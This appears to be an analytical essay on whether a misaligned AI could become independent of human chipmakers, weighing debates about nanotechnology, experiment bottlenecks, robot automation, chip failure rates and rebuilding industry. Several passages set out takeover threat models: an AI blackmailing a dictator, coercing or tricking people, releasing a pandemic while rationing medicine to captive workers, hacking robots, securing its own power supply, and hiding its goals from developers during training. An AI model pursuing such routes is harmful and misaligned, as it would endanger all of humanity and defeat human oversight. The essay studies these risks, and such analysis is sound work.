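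Nanotechnology has no such archive. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* points out that an experienced engineer's new circuit board often works the first time because manufacturers have already studied every component on it. Nobody has a catalogue of well-understood parts for nanomachines. The head of a molecular nanotechnology company said in another online discussion that simulations of the reactions that would build diamond take days or weeks and are hard to reconcile with laboratory results. A program could learn a better approximation, but it would need measurements for training and testing. He compared the problem to guessing how many fingers he was holding behind his back, which would be no easier after a billion years of thought.

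Living computers have the same gap, since there are no past attempts at putting a trained mind into neurons for an AI to study.

An AI might try to calculate the missing data, since physicists know the laws that govern atoms. Titotal explained in another post why such calculations are slow. Every electron affects every other, so an exact description of 28 electrons in a salt crystal would take more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. In titotal's illustration, a fast one handles 100 electrons in a minute on a 128-core machine, but the work grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so 10,000 take two years. A more accurate method would take 19,000 years for the same number. Even the most careful version of that method was off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide in calculating the band gap, a property transistors depend on.

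An AI designer would have ways around this. Large, stiff, slow-moving parts can be simulated with much cruder methods, as the head of the nanotechnology company agreed, and heavy computation is needed mainly where chemical bonds form or break. Drexler has pointed out that engineers cope with ignorance by adding safety margins. They don't calculate the strength of a grade of steel from the laws of physics. They look it up or pull on a sample until it breaks, then design a wing that is stronger than it needs to be. That helps the case for speed, but the strengths engineers look up also came from tests. And building diamond mechanically consists of forming and breaking bonds, which is where the cruder methods fail.

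A superintelligence would probably find better algorithms, which would also help, but it would have to run them on the computers it already has. One commenter argued that this makes the problem circular, because the AI would need enormous computing power to design nanotechnology without experiments, and would need nanotechnology to get that computing power. This argument holds only if no shortcut exists, and AlphaFold shows that shortcuts sometimes do.

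A thought experiment from the same discussion as the fingers shows how much people disagree. One participant imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, thinking for a billion years with a fixed computing budget and no interesting experiments. He guessed they would have a 40% chance of working out how to build nanotechnology. The head of the nanotechnology company thought they would have no chance.

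### Two hundred rounds

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only two and a half times faster.

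The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose that inventing a new kind of computer takes 200 rounds of experiment, and that each round depends on the result of the last. Suppose also that each round takes three days, since Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that some companies making DNA to order already boasted of a 72-hour turnaround. The experiments then take 600 days, however fast the AI thinks. If human researchers also needed a month of thought between rounds, they would take 6,600 days, or about 18 years. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would need only about four minutes of thought per round, so it would finish in just over 600 days, about 11 times as fast as the humans.

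Nobody knows how many rounds of experiments would be needed, and the length of a round depends on the technology. Cortical Labs, for example, needs about three months to turn stem cells into neurons ready for an experiment.

| Rounds, one after another | At three days each | At three months each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 days | 15 months |
| 20 | 60 days | 5 years |
| 200 | 600 days | 50 years |

An AI that needed 20 rounds of experiments to grow a brain would risk losing the hardware it runs on before it finished, because AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last five to seven years. An AI ordering proteins could complete 200 rounds in that time, if it had a laboratory and the power stayed on.

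The argument for speed is therefore mostly that an AI would need few rounds of experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways to reduce that number. An AI might realise that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It might ask many questions in a single messy experiment and untangle the results by thinking harder. Instead of ordering many drugs separately, it might order one bacterium that carries the genes to make them all, or design a bacterium that takes instructions by radio. It could also build a device that works if any of its ten best guesses is right. Engineers did something like this with the first GPS satellites, which carried two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not.

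People already adapt in this way when experiments are expensive. Software engineers release programs that only partly work and fix them later, but the builders of space probes spend years getting the design right because they can't repair a probe after launch. The Human Genome Project was planned to take 15 years and took 13, with most of the mapping done in the last two using better methods. That is still a long time, though an AI more intelligent than the human researchers might have needed less.

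Running experiments in parallel is the most powerful of these tricks, but it has limits. If 200 independent experiments take three days each, an AI with enough equipment can finish them all in three days. If each result decides the next experiment, the AI can still run the follow-up experiments for every possible result in advance. With two possible results per round, doing ten rounds at once takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments, and 200 rounds shrink to 20 batches lasting 60 days in total. With ten possible results per round, ten rounds at once would take more than a billion experiments. An unexpected result would also make the later rounds in its batch useless. Such surprises are much of the reason for doing experiments in unfamiliar areas, so parallel experiments work best in familiar areas, where the AI needs them least.

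General relativity is Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite example of a theory that did not need to wait for a test. Astronomers checked it during the eclipse of 1919, but it already explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury, and careful thinkers could see that it was right. The example is persuasive about theories, but engineering is harder, because a factory has to work and a design with one wrong part may produce nothing useful.

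Yudkowsky himself makes a similar point in the MIRI essay when discussing how to train an AI safely. He writes that building nanotechnology is too expensive for an AI to learn by failing a million times, so any AI that manages it must carry over skills from very different tasks. That makes the prospect more alarming to him, because the AI would have to be extraordinarily good at generalising. It also means his fast scenario depends on an ability that nobody can test in advance on the real problem.

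### A million superintelligences for a year

In 2023, Kokotajlo argued it was plausible that a million superintelligences working for a year could develop some very powerful nanofactory-like thing. He reasoned that a galaxy full of them could surely do it, so a million probably could too. Titotal replied that a galaxy has room for a planet of laboratories and another of computers, while the Earth has limited resources. Titotal argued that the AIs could not assemble experiments on the necessary scale within a year unless they already had nanotechnology, and that building the research facilities alone might take longer than a year.

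Titotal had elsewhere gone through Yudkowsky's route step by step, asking whether an AI could get each one right in the first few tries with almost no experiments. Persuading somebody to mix the proteins looked easy, but getting the design of the first factory right looked unlikely, because it would rely on several uncertain models, each depending on the last. Titotal put the chance that at least one step would fail this test at above 99%. A failed batch would delay the AI, which might have to build a laboratory to find out what went wrong, and that would mean buying property, hiring people and inventing a cover story. A working nanofactory would speed up experiments enormously, but the AI would have to make the first one without that help.

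Kokotajlo replied that this whole line of reasoning would have ruled out cars and flying machines in 1600. Titotal answered that "at least 100 years" would have been a correct forecast at the time, and that for every idea that changed the world, a hundred others turned out to be impractical. Kokotajlo countered that a sceptic extrapolating from the progress of the day would have said at least 5,000 years, because the world economy then took roughly 600 years to double, compared with about 20 now. Titotal thought this was a better argument, but would never have confidently made a forecast that long.

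Kokotajlo is right that research has sped up in the past and that AI could speed it up again. But we can't tell from that history how much of the work a mind can do without equipment, because the number of laboratories also grew as economic growth sped up. He suggested spreading the uncertainty about the research effort needed over many orders of magnitude, then estimating how many of them a million superintelligences could cover in a year, but neither he nor titotal wanted to do the calculation.

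Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the AI has at the start. Titotal imagined an AI that needs nanotechnology to take over the world and must therefore work in secret, perhaps by blackmailing the dictator of a small country into starting a research programme. Kokotajlo did not assume that nanotechnology comes before the takeover. AIs that already ran the world's laboratories, or that did the research openly for companies that wanted the results, could skip the year of building and hiding, but they would still have to wait for each experiment.

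### What AI has done in laboratories so far

The most careful test of whether AI helps with hands-on work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use language models and a group that had only the internet. The tasks resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

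The trial tested 2025 models with people who were learning to use a pipette, so it provides little evidence about what a superintelligence could invent. But it is relevant to the stage at which an AI relies on unskilled helpers. Models that answer biology questions well did not turn beginners into competent technicians, and a botched experiment wastes a round of testing just as a bad idea does.

AI has done much better at designing molecules. Pacesa and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, used AlphaFold 2 to design proteins that attach to chosen targets. Depending on the target, between 10% and 100% of the designs they tested worked, whereas earlier methods often required screening thousands of candidates. This is direct evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that better reasoning can replace experiments, and it concerns the first stage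 of Yudkowsky's route. However, attaching to a target is far simpler than assembling into a factory, and AlphaFold 2 was trained on a large archive of natural proteins.

In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) designed whole genomes rather than single proteins. Their models, trained on the DNA of many organisms, wrote new versions of a small virus that infects bacteria. The team made roughly 300 of them and tested them in parallel, and 16 worked. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an AI would work in much the same way, testing many designs at once and accepting that most would fail. The result is impressive partly because a virus is a tiny machine that gets copied. But the team started from a natural virus with about 5,400 letters of DNA, and the bacteria supplied all the machinery for copying it. An AI designing a cell that computes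 like a chip would have no natural template to start from.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and let it choose its own experiments to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. It tried more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and, by the companies' own account, cut the cost by 40%. The robots ran many experiments in parallel, averaging about 6,000 a round. The problem suited this method because every mixture produced some protein, so the AI could move towards mixtures that produced more. A nanofactory that fails to assemble would not give the AI a similar measure of progress.

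Claims that an AI has made a discovery should be checked against the information it already had. In February 2025, Google announced that its "AI co-scientist" had taken two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same explanation and had not yet published it. New Scientist then reported that the system had drawn on a 2023 paper in which the team had published an important part of the answer, and Penadés said that every part of the answer had been published separately.

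Even on that account, the AI found an answer in old data, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect a better reasoner to do. But it could do this because people had spent years in the laboratory producing that data, and the team had to run its own experiments to show that the answer was right.

Automated laboratories can also get their results wrong. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists led by Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that none was new, partly because the automated analysis had mistaken known compounds for new ones. A better AI would make fewer of these mistakes, but they are easiest to make with materials that have no reliable reference measurements, and an AI inventing a new kind of computer would be working with those materials.

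## Could an AI outlast its makers without any new kind of computer?

Inventing a new kind of computer could take an AI years of waiting for experiments, so it has good reason to keep using the kind it already runs on. It could do this without human chipmakers if robots took over the chip industry. If the robots weren't ready, it could run on the world's existing chips while it rebuilt the industry, or keep people working for as long as it needed them.

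### Robots in the chip industry

The debate between Cotra and Lee, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, is mainly about robots. Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI is fifty years, compared with ten or fewer for Cotra, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Their views are closer than their forecasts, because Lee would not be surprised if AIs were intelligent enough within ten years, but he doubts that they would have the robot bodies they need.

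Lee has spent years writing about robots that work but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunches at four miles an hour, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects thin profit margins and the cost of repairs and human helpers. He draws a similar lesson from self-driving cars. About ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, but it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

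Those last fractions of a per cent matter more to an AI without people. A robot that performs 1,000 operations a day fails ten times a day at 99% reliability and once every ten days at 99.99%. A delivery company can send somebody to fix a stuck robot, but a self-sufficient AI would have to send another robot, which would also fail some of the time.

Lee's main doubt about the hardware concerns hands. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force, which people judge with the many touch sensors in their hands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers don't yet have sensors good enough to record the training data for such skills. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Lee also wonders whether steel and plastic are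 the wrong materials. Nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch, and robot fingers don't heal after a cut.

Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots useful. Factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands of them. She asked Lee whether, if production doubled every year and everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough, he would extrapolate the trend. He granted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but said repairs were a separate problem.

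Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output annually. If the robots never wore out, there would be 10 million of them by the end of the tenth year. If each lasted only a week because, as in Lee's example, a motor in the elbow grinds down, keeping 10 million at work would take 520 million new robots a year, which the same trend would not reach until the seventeenth year. Poor durability would therefore cause a delay of only seven years if production kept doubling, but it would not, because hardly anyone would buy robots that last a week.

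Lee expects companies to choose cheaper machines that stay in one place and to hire a person to bring them boxes of parts. Machines would then do 95 to 99% of many jobs, and people would do the rest. If people did only 1% of the work, the same workforce could support a hundred times the output, but the economy would still stop if those people died. Companies have little reason to pay to automate the last 1%, though an AI could not become independent of people without doing so.

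Modern fabs already resemble this, with wafers travelling in sealed pods along ceiling tracks and people rarely touching them, yet the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC still employs more than 80,000 people. Lee suspects that the routine jobs have mostly gone and that the remaining workers fix machines, often at night and with knowledge hard to find outside Taiwan. He asks why replacing them would be hugely profitable if the fab ran no faster without them. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more fabs, because TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, adds that companies trying to build fabs in America struggle to find trained workers. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but he thinks the real shortage may be of Taiwanese expertise, which robots would not supply unless somebody taught them.

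Collier also asked about the thousands of obscure industries that supply the chip industry, where automation is less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of those jobs at once, much as language models learned to write essays, program and answer history questions at around the same time. This is probably the weakest part of her timetable, since one missing ingredient can halt production. An AI could reduce the problem by stockpiling parts it needs only in small amounts, but it would first have to know which parts those were.

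Lee and Cotra agree on much of what would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots there are and what the robots can do. Lee would also look at price and ease of repair, and he thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Cotra wants to see a graph of how robot hands are improving, and would move her forecast for robots later if general-purpose control software stagnated over the next few years.

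### How fast robots could build more robots

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has estimated how fast an economy could grow if labour were free. It used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and estimated that such an economy could double about once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

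A simplified calculation shows where such a number could come from. Suppose an economy's machines, buildings and stocks are worth three years of its output, and it reinvests everything it makes. It grows by a third each year, minus perhaps 5% for wear, so it doubles in a little under three years. To double in one year, it would need equipment worth only about one year's output. That is more plausible for an economy that builds no homes or shops, runs its machines day and night, and uses the cheap, disposable infrastructure that Forethought expects a fast-growing economy to use. If its industry doubled every year, an AI left with a complete industrial base one-hundredth the size of today's would be back at today's scale in under seven years.

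Reaching that point would be slower. In *the industrial explosion*, a self-described rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar explain why industry should lag behind software. They think AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it is trained, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for the physical economy eventually doubling every week, and the limits that natural resources would set.

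These estimates all come from one organisation, and they assume that machines can do every job, which Lee doubts. They are better evidence of what would happen after AI became self-sufficient than of when it would become so.

### Living off what people leave behind

An AI might not need a working chip industry at the moment the last person died. Byrnes argued this in the same comment exchange where he mentioned growing brains in vats. He asked his critic to imagine that everyone on Earth died at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots would scavenge more chips and solar panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from salvaged parts to speed up the work. Byrnes conceded that the AI would take a long time to learn to run the semiconductor supply chain, but said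 it would have "all the time in the world".

His critic had claimed that such machines would stop working within weeks or months without human industry, and that an AI that had not automated the economy first would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots. Byrnes asked what exactly would break. He argued that solar cells can work for thirty years, one robot can repair another, and the AI could find decent graphics cards in every house on the street. The critic answered that the electricity grid would collapse within days, so the AI would have no power to build anything.

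Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel for this reason. Many home systems shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get around this with car batteries and wires. The quantities are manageable. Sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre, so panels that convert 20% of it yield 40 watts per square metre, and a gaming computer drawing 500 watts needs about 12.5 square metres of panel. Running it through a twelve-hour night takes six kilowatt-hours, or about ten ordinary car batteries drained completely, which would soon ruin them. One electric car's battery could power it for more than a week of such nights.

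The critic, who had not realised that Byrnes's AI was off the grid, then agreed that on that assumption it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, "painfully and slowly", and that a misaligned AI was therefore an existential threat. This is a large concession, but it does not cover an AI that starts inside a data centre on the grid, which was the case the critic had meant to discuss.

The concession also depends on how much computing the AI needs. Byrnes expects a human-level AI to fit on roughly one chip, while the critic thinks the first AIs powerful enough to transform the world will need more. A language model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need at least 42 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, or a data-centre server with eight large processors. Such a server draws around 10 kilowatts, which would take about 250 square metres of solar panels, no more than the roof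 of a large building. But if controlling one robot took 10,000 processors at 700 watts each, as some people seem to assume, every robot would need 17.5 hectares of panels and the plan would fail.

Robots are the other scarce item. Byrnes notes that students have built clumsy remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, even without fingers. The robots could do this because people were steering them, which supports Cotra's view that controlling robots is a larger obstacle than building their bodies. Rebuilding an electric motor is much harder than these household tasks, though. In an earlier online discussion of the same idea, one participant suspected that each generation of salvaged robots would be less reliable and less precise than the one before, and that the work would wear out the originals.

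The starting number of robots matters a great deal. Growing from two robots to 10 million takes about 22 doublings, or 22 years if the robots need a year to double. An AI that began with 10,000 would need only ten doublings. Having only two robots is also riskier. If each robot has a one in ten chance of breaking beyond repair before building a successor, the chance of losing them all is one in a hundred with two robots and one in ten billion with ten, provided that the failures are independent. Byrnes's scenario also depends on everyone being dead, since a handful of survivors could smash two robots and a solar panel.

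Readers of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, have suggested limiting robots as a safeguard, for example by refusing to build humanoid robots or forbidding anyone to control repair robots over the internet. Such rules could delay an AI that needs millions of robots, but they would be much less useful against one that needs only a few and can wait, because they would then have to cover machines that students build.

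Yudkowsky has taken a position close to Byrnes's, although he prefers nanotechnology as an example. When someone suggested that a moderately smart AI could use existing robots to rebuild after the world economy collapsed, he called this false, but said he rather expected that a superintelligence could do it. That person had pointed out that much of the economy exists to feed, house, transport and entertain people, and that an AI could leave those parts in ruins. Cotra's guess that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people is consistent with this point about the economy, since that is only about 1% of the world's workers.

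### How long the chips would last

The AI would have to finish rebuilding before it ran out of chips. If a fraction *f* of the remaining chips fails each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*. If 5% fail each year, half remain after ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years.

Measured failure rates are similar, but not directly comparable. Meta reported in 2024 that during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faults in the GPUs' memory another 72 times. If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled a GPU, the loss would have been about 9% a year. The actual loss was probably lower, because restarting or repairing a GPU often clears a fault. Meta's chips were also new and heavily used, so the figure does not show how often twenty-year-old chips fail. At the pessimistic end, AI Impacts' estimate of GPU lifetime implies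 a loss of roughly one in six each year.

The table starts with 100 million usable chips, a cautious figure given that Byrnes thinks there are hundreds of millions.

| Chips lost each year | Time until half are left | Left after 10 years | Left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 60 million | 7.7 million |
| 9% (Meta's faults, all counted as permanent) | 7.3 years | 39 million | 900,000 |
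| One in six (AI Impacts) | 3.8 years | 16 million | 11,000 |

If an AI needed 10 million chips to run the workforce that rebuilds the industry, it would fall below that number after about 45 years at the lowest rate, 24 at the middle rate and 13 at the highest. Lee thought humanity might need decades to restart the fabs if the industry's workers vanished. So at the middle and highest rates, an AI could have too few chips before it restarted the fabs if it learned no faster than people.

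The AI could make its supply of chips last longer, however. Byrnes expects it to keep them free of dust and far cooler than their specification allows. Cooling probably helps, since engineers who studied more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that reliability depended heavily on how well the machine carried heat away. Titan's GPUs also needed rounds of rework on their mechanical assemblies and circuit boards, so other parts can fail before the silicon does, and a robot that could solder might save many cards. While robots were scarce, the AI would have little work for 100 million copies of itself, so it could leave most of the chips switched off in a dry warehouse. A constant failure rate over fifty years is still a guess, since old electronics may fail faster as solder cracks and capacitors dry out.

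### Printing chips slowly

Byrnes also thinks the AI could rebuild a much simpler chip industry than the one people have, because human companies have optimised theirs for cost. His example is electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit with a narrow beam of electrons instead of printing the whole pattern with light. The beam can draw finer lines than extreme ultraviolet machines can print, and by his account the equipment, which needs no lasers firing at droplets of tin, is vastly easier to build. Researchers routinely adapt electron microscopes for the purpose, so an AI could find some of the machines in universities. The method is extremely slow, so Byrnes imagines warehouses covering square kilometres and holding millions of the machines.

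A rough calculation supports this. The resist, the coating on the wafer that the electron beam exposes, typically needs about 100 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre. An electron beam narrow enough for the smallest features carries about a billionth of a coulomb per second. For a large processor of eight square centimetres, with the pattern covering half its area, one layer takes 400,000 seconds, or about four and a half days. Twenty fine layers take about three months, so one machine makes around four chips a year. A modern extreme ultraviolet machine can expose about 200 wafers an hour, each holding around 60 such chips, so matching its output for a single layer would take more than a million electron-beam machines.

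The AI would not need to match it. Replacing 5% of 100 million chips each year would take about 1.25 million electron-beam machines, but sustaining one million chips at the same rate would take only about 12,500. Allowing for memory chips and defective products would raise both numbers. The industry already uses machines with hundreds of thousands of parallel beams to write the master patterns for ordinary lithography. Using these would sharply reduce the number of machines needed, but would lose some of the simplicity that makes Byrnes's idea attractive.

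Byrnes's argument is therefore sound about lithography, the hardest step to copy, but it addresses the other steps less fully. The AI would still have to grow pure silicon crystals, slice them, deposit and etch dozens of layers, add the right impurities, and connect the finished chips, all without contamination. Simpler versions of each step exist, because people made chips for decades before extreme ultraviolet light, and a patient AI could choose the easiest version each time. Nobody has worked out how many people or robots such a simplified industry would need, and whether 13 years or 45 is long enough depends on that number.

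### Keeping people at work

An AI that already had people working for it could avoid this race. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could earn or steal a lot of money within days or weeks, break into most of the world's computers, and then hire, bribe, persuade, threaten or trick people into doing what it wanted. He notes that Joseph Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union with ordinary human intelligence, and asks why an AI could not do the same.

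His critic replied that Stalin was willing to wait a long time, already held a powerful post as General Secretary, made and broke alliances, and did not have to build a civilisation from nothing. In the critic's view, most coups succeed because people come to accept one group as the new authority, and the critic expects a successful AI takeover to work the same way. This argument is about speed, and it makes continued human labour look more likely. Others noted that such a system would need little force. Police officers already arrest people because a computer shows a warrant, and most employees do what they are told. An investment fund run by an AI could buy companies and hand their decisions to AIs, and few people would object if profits rose.

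The difficulty would be the number of workers needed. Cotra suggested that an AI population might need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots. Lee thought tens of millions of people more likely, because the jobs that need them are scattered across the world. For example, someone has to work at the mine in Chile that supplies an ingredient, and someone else has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. Better management would reduce the total. *The industrial explosion* estimates that the best manual workers are two to six times as productive as the average, and that AI instructions could bring most workers much closer to the best.

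Those workers would need food, housing, doctors and children to replace them, so a workforce of 20 million would require a society several times that size. To keep such a society going, an AI would have to leave much of the human economy running. People would survive the takeover for as long as the AI did so, and they could still go on strike or sabotage the machines.

A harsher version uses far fewer people. In a reply to Yudkowsky's argument that a pandemic could not replace nanotechnology, another writer proposed combining a pandemic with a scarce medicine that holds the disease off without curing it. The AI would give the medicine to a small group of workers, chosen because they seemed unlikely to cause trouble. They would maintain its hardware and start building a new industry while everyone else died. Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable does something similar on a larger scale, with a virus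 and rationed cures.

A small workforce could not run today's chip industry, but it might keep existing chips running. A large nuclear power station employs about a thousand people, refuels every 18 to 24 months, and produces about a gigawatt, enough to run and cool roughly 700,000 data-centre processors. Several thousand people with stored fuel and spare parts might therefore sustain a very large population of AIs for some years. At Meta's rate of faults, half the processors would have failed after seven years, so the workers would have to spend that time building robots. Needing the medicine would give them a strong reason to obey, but once they understood what the robots were for, they would have an equally strong reason to sabotage the work.

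Cotra thinks it matters greatly whether AIs need a million people or a thousand. An AI that needs a million must control something like a country, but one that needs a few hundred might find enough volunteers.

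## What is left of the argument without the new computer?

Even if nobody can grow a computer or build one molecule by molecule, there is still a case for worrying about AI takeover, because an AI might outlast its makers by using robots, salvaged chips or a captive workforce. Some parts of that case may become weaker, though, and writing the argument out as separate premises helps show which.

1. People build AIs that together outperform humanity at planning, research and persuasion.
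2. Some of these AIs have goals that conflict with human freedom or survival, and nobody corrects them in time.
3. Such AIs could take control of the world, and people could not take it back.
4. Once in control, they would have reason to kill people, or to use the Earth in ways that kill people.
5. They could keep their computers running, and make new ones, with nobody left alive.
6. They could reach that position within weeks or months of becoming superintelligent.
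7. They could do so before people understood what was happening.

Premise 5 introduces independence from human chip-making, and premises 6 and 7 concern how quickly and how visibly the AIs reach it. Yudkowsky in effect merges premises 3 and 5, because his AI wins control by becoming independent, whereas Karnofsky's AIs could win control while people are still making their chips.

Suppose that no AI, however intelligent, could make a useful computer except in a fab. This rules out grown brains, thinking colonies of bacteria, and molecular factories that make ordinary chips. The table shows how this affects four conclusions that people draw from the premises.

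| Conclusion | Premises it needs | Without the new computer | What it then depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs could take control of the world | 1 to 3 | Unchanged | Whether people could use the AIs' dependence on them to regain control |
| AIs could wipe out humanity and survive | 1 to 5 | Still possible, but probably later | Robots able to run and rebuild industry |
| This could happen soon after a superintelligence appears | 1 to 6 | Much weaker | How many robots and factories already exist by then |
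| People would have little warning | 1 to 5, and 7 | Weaker for physical preparations, unchanged for the AIs' intentions | Whether people recognise ordinary automation as a danger |

### Control of the world

Christiano, who is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, accepts the first conclusion without relying on any technology beyond the ordinary chips in a server farm. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to the MIRI essay, he writes that if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future.

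The best reason for doubt is that an AI that relied on human chipmakers would be vulnerable to a strike, so people might take control back. But a strike at the chip factories would work slowly. Even if 9% of the AI's chips failed each year, the highest rate that Meta's figures suggest, it would lose less than 5% of its computing capacity in six months without new ones, and the strikers would need food during that time. A strike at the power stations would be much more effective, because a data centre stops once its electricity is cut off and its reserves run out. The human workers with the most leverage over an AI might therefore be the ones who supply its electricity. An AI that used robots to run enough power stations, or secured its own solar panels, could make its control very hard to reverse long before it could make a chip.

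### Human extinction

Extinction requires more, as Yudkowsky explained in an online discussion. A reader had suggested that he talk about engineered viruses instead of diamond-strength machines. The reader thought ten pandemics a month would make the point and would require little beyond existing biology. Yudkowsky replied that pandemics were not a valid substitute, because an artificial superintelligence "needs its own manufacturing infrastructure" before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers turned on. His example was the altered algae that would build the AI's computers.

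A pandemic would accomplish the killing in premise 4 but would not satisfy premise 5. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs some way for the AI to make things without people, and nanotechnology is only one example. If diamond machines are impossible, the AI would need another way. Existing robots might be enough, since Yudkowsky rather expects that a superintelligence could rebuild an economy with them. By his account, then, extinction remains possible without the new computer.

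Others say that the risk doesn't require nanotechnology because there are many routes to takeover and an AI needs only one. One commenter imagined a hidden AI hacking many of the robots in a society full of household and factory robots, all at the same moment. The reader who proposed pandemics suggested that an AI could persuade people to build data centres with their own power supplies, or wait until companies did so for their own reasons, and then release its diseases. The same reader suggested that it could recruit and arm people willing to betray everyone else, and have them help rebuild industry after the killing.

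Having many routes makes an argument stronger only if the routes can fail separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has four possible routes to independence, one of which is a new kind of computer, and that each has a 30% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 76%, or 66% without the new computer. But if nobody is to be left alive, the other three routes all need robots that can run industry alone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such robots are possible in time, and that each of the three routes has a 60% chance of working if they are. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 63%, or 47% without the new computer. The new computer matters more in the second case because it is the only route that doesn't depend on robots.

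The other routes may also take longer but remain possible. In her debate with Lee, Cotra calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone", and premise 5 doesn't specify a date. An AI that had to wait thirty years for good enough robots could still kill everyone once it had them. Extinction by an AI that means to survive would be ruled out only if machines never fully replace people, and Lee gives that a 10 to 20% chance.

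### How soon after superintelligence

The new computer matters most to the claim that a takeover could happen quickly. A commenter on titotal's history of diamond nanotechnology called nanotechnology a "load bearing part" of the story in which an AI kills everyone without visible preparation, because it lets the AI quickly build more computing material without maintaining a worldwide supply chain. The commenter thought this was probably right if an AI could build and debug the first self-copying factory without a long series of slow experiments, and probably wrong otherwise. Another reader objected that Yudkowsky often says nanotechnology isn't load-bearing. Extinction is possible without it, but the commenter was talking about sudden extinction, which is much harder to explain without nanotechnology.

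A superintelligence would start with the robots and factories that already exist, and thinking faster would not add to them. If it needed 10 million robots to do without people and the world had 100,000, their number would have to double about 6.6 times. That would take more than six and a half years at one doubling a year, or about 20 months at one every three months. Machines that doubled once a day, as algae can, would take a week.

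The gap would be shorter if robots were already common when the superintelligence arrived. Cotra expects companies to automate physical and mental work in parallel, so an AI might not have long to wait. Starting from a similar view, one participant in the discussion about pandemics concluded that if existing kinds of robot were enough, an AI somewhat more capable than today's might decide to get rid of people long before any AI could invent nanotechnology. In that case, doubts about nanotechnology would not be reassuring.

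Christiano has a different objection to the fast story. He accepts that a single failure could quickly lead to doom if somebody were magically given an extraordinarily powerful AI, but he thinks events are very unlikely to go this way. He expects that before an AI can decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs will either "kill humans in more boring ways" or radically advance human research. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky about the order of events. He doesn't claim that nanotechnology is impossible, and he doesn't consider the more boring killings any less serious.

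His reason is that training is gradual. Companies constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and he thinks this would select strongly against any AI that held back its abilities while waiting for a chance to attack. People would therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one could develop molecular nanotechnology. He also expects AIs to get steadily better at improving themselves, by doing research much as people do, without crossing a threshold beyond which progress suddenly becomes much faster.

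Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument. The point about training has a gap, because an AI could display every ability its developers ask for and hide only its goals. It might also have abilities that nobody thought to test. The point is much stronger against a long period of secret research, because an AI whose developers reward it for research results has to produce them.

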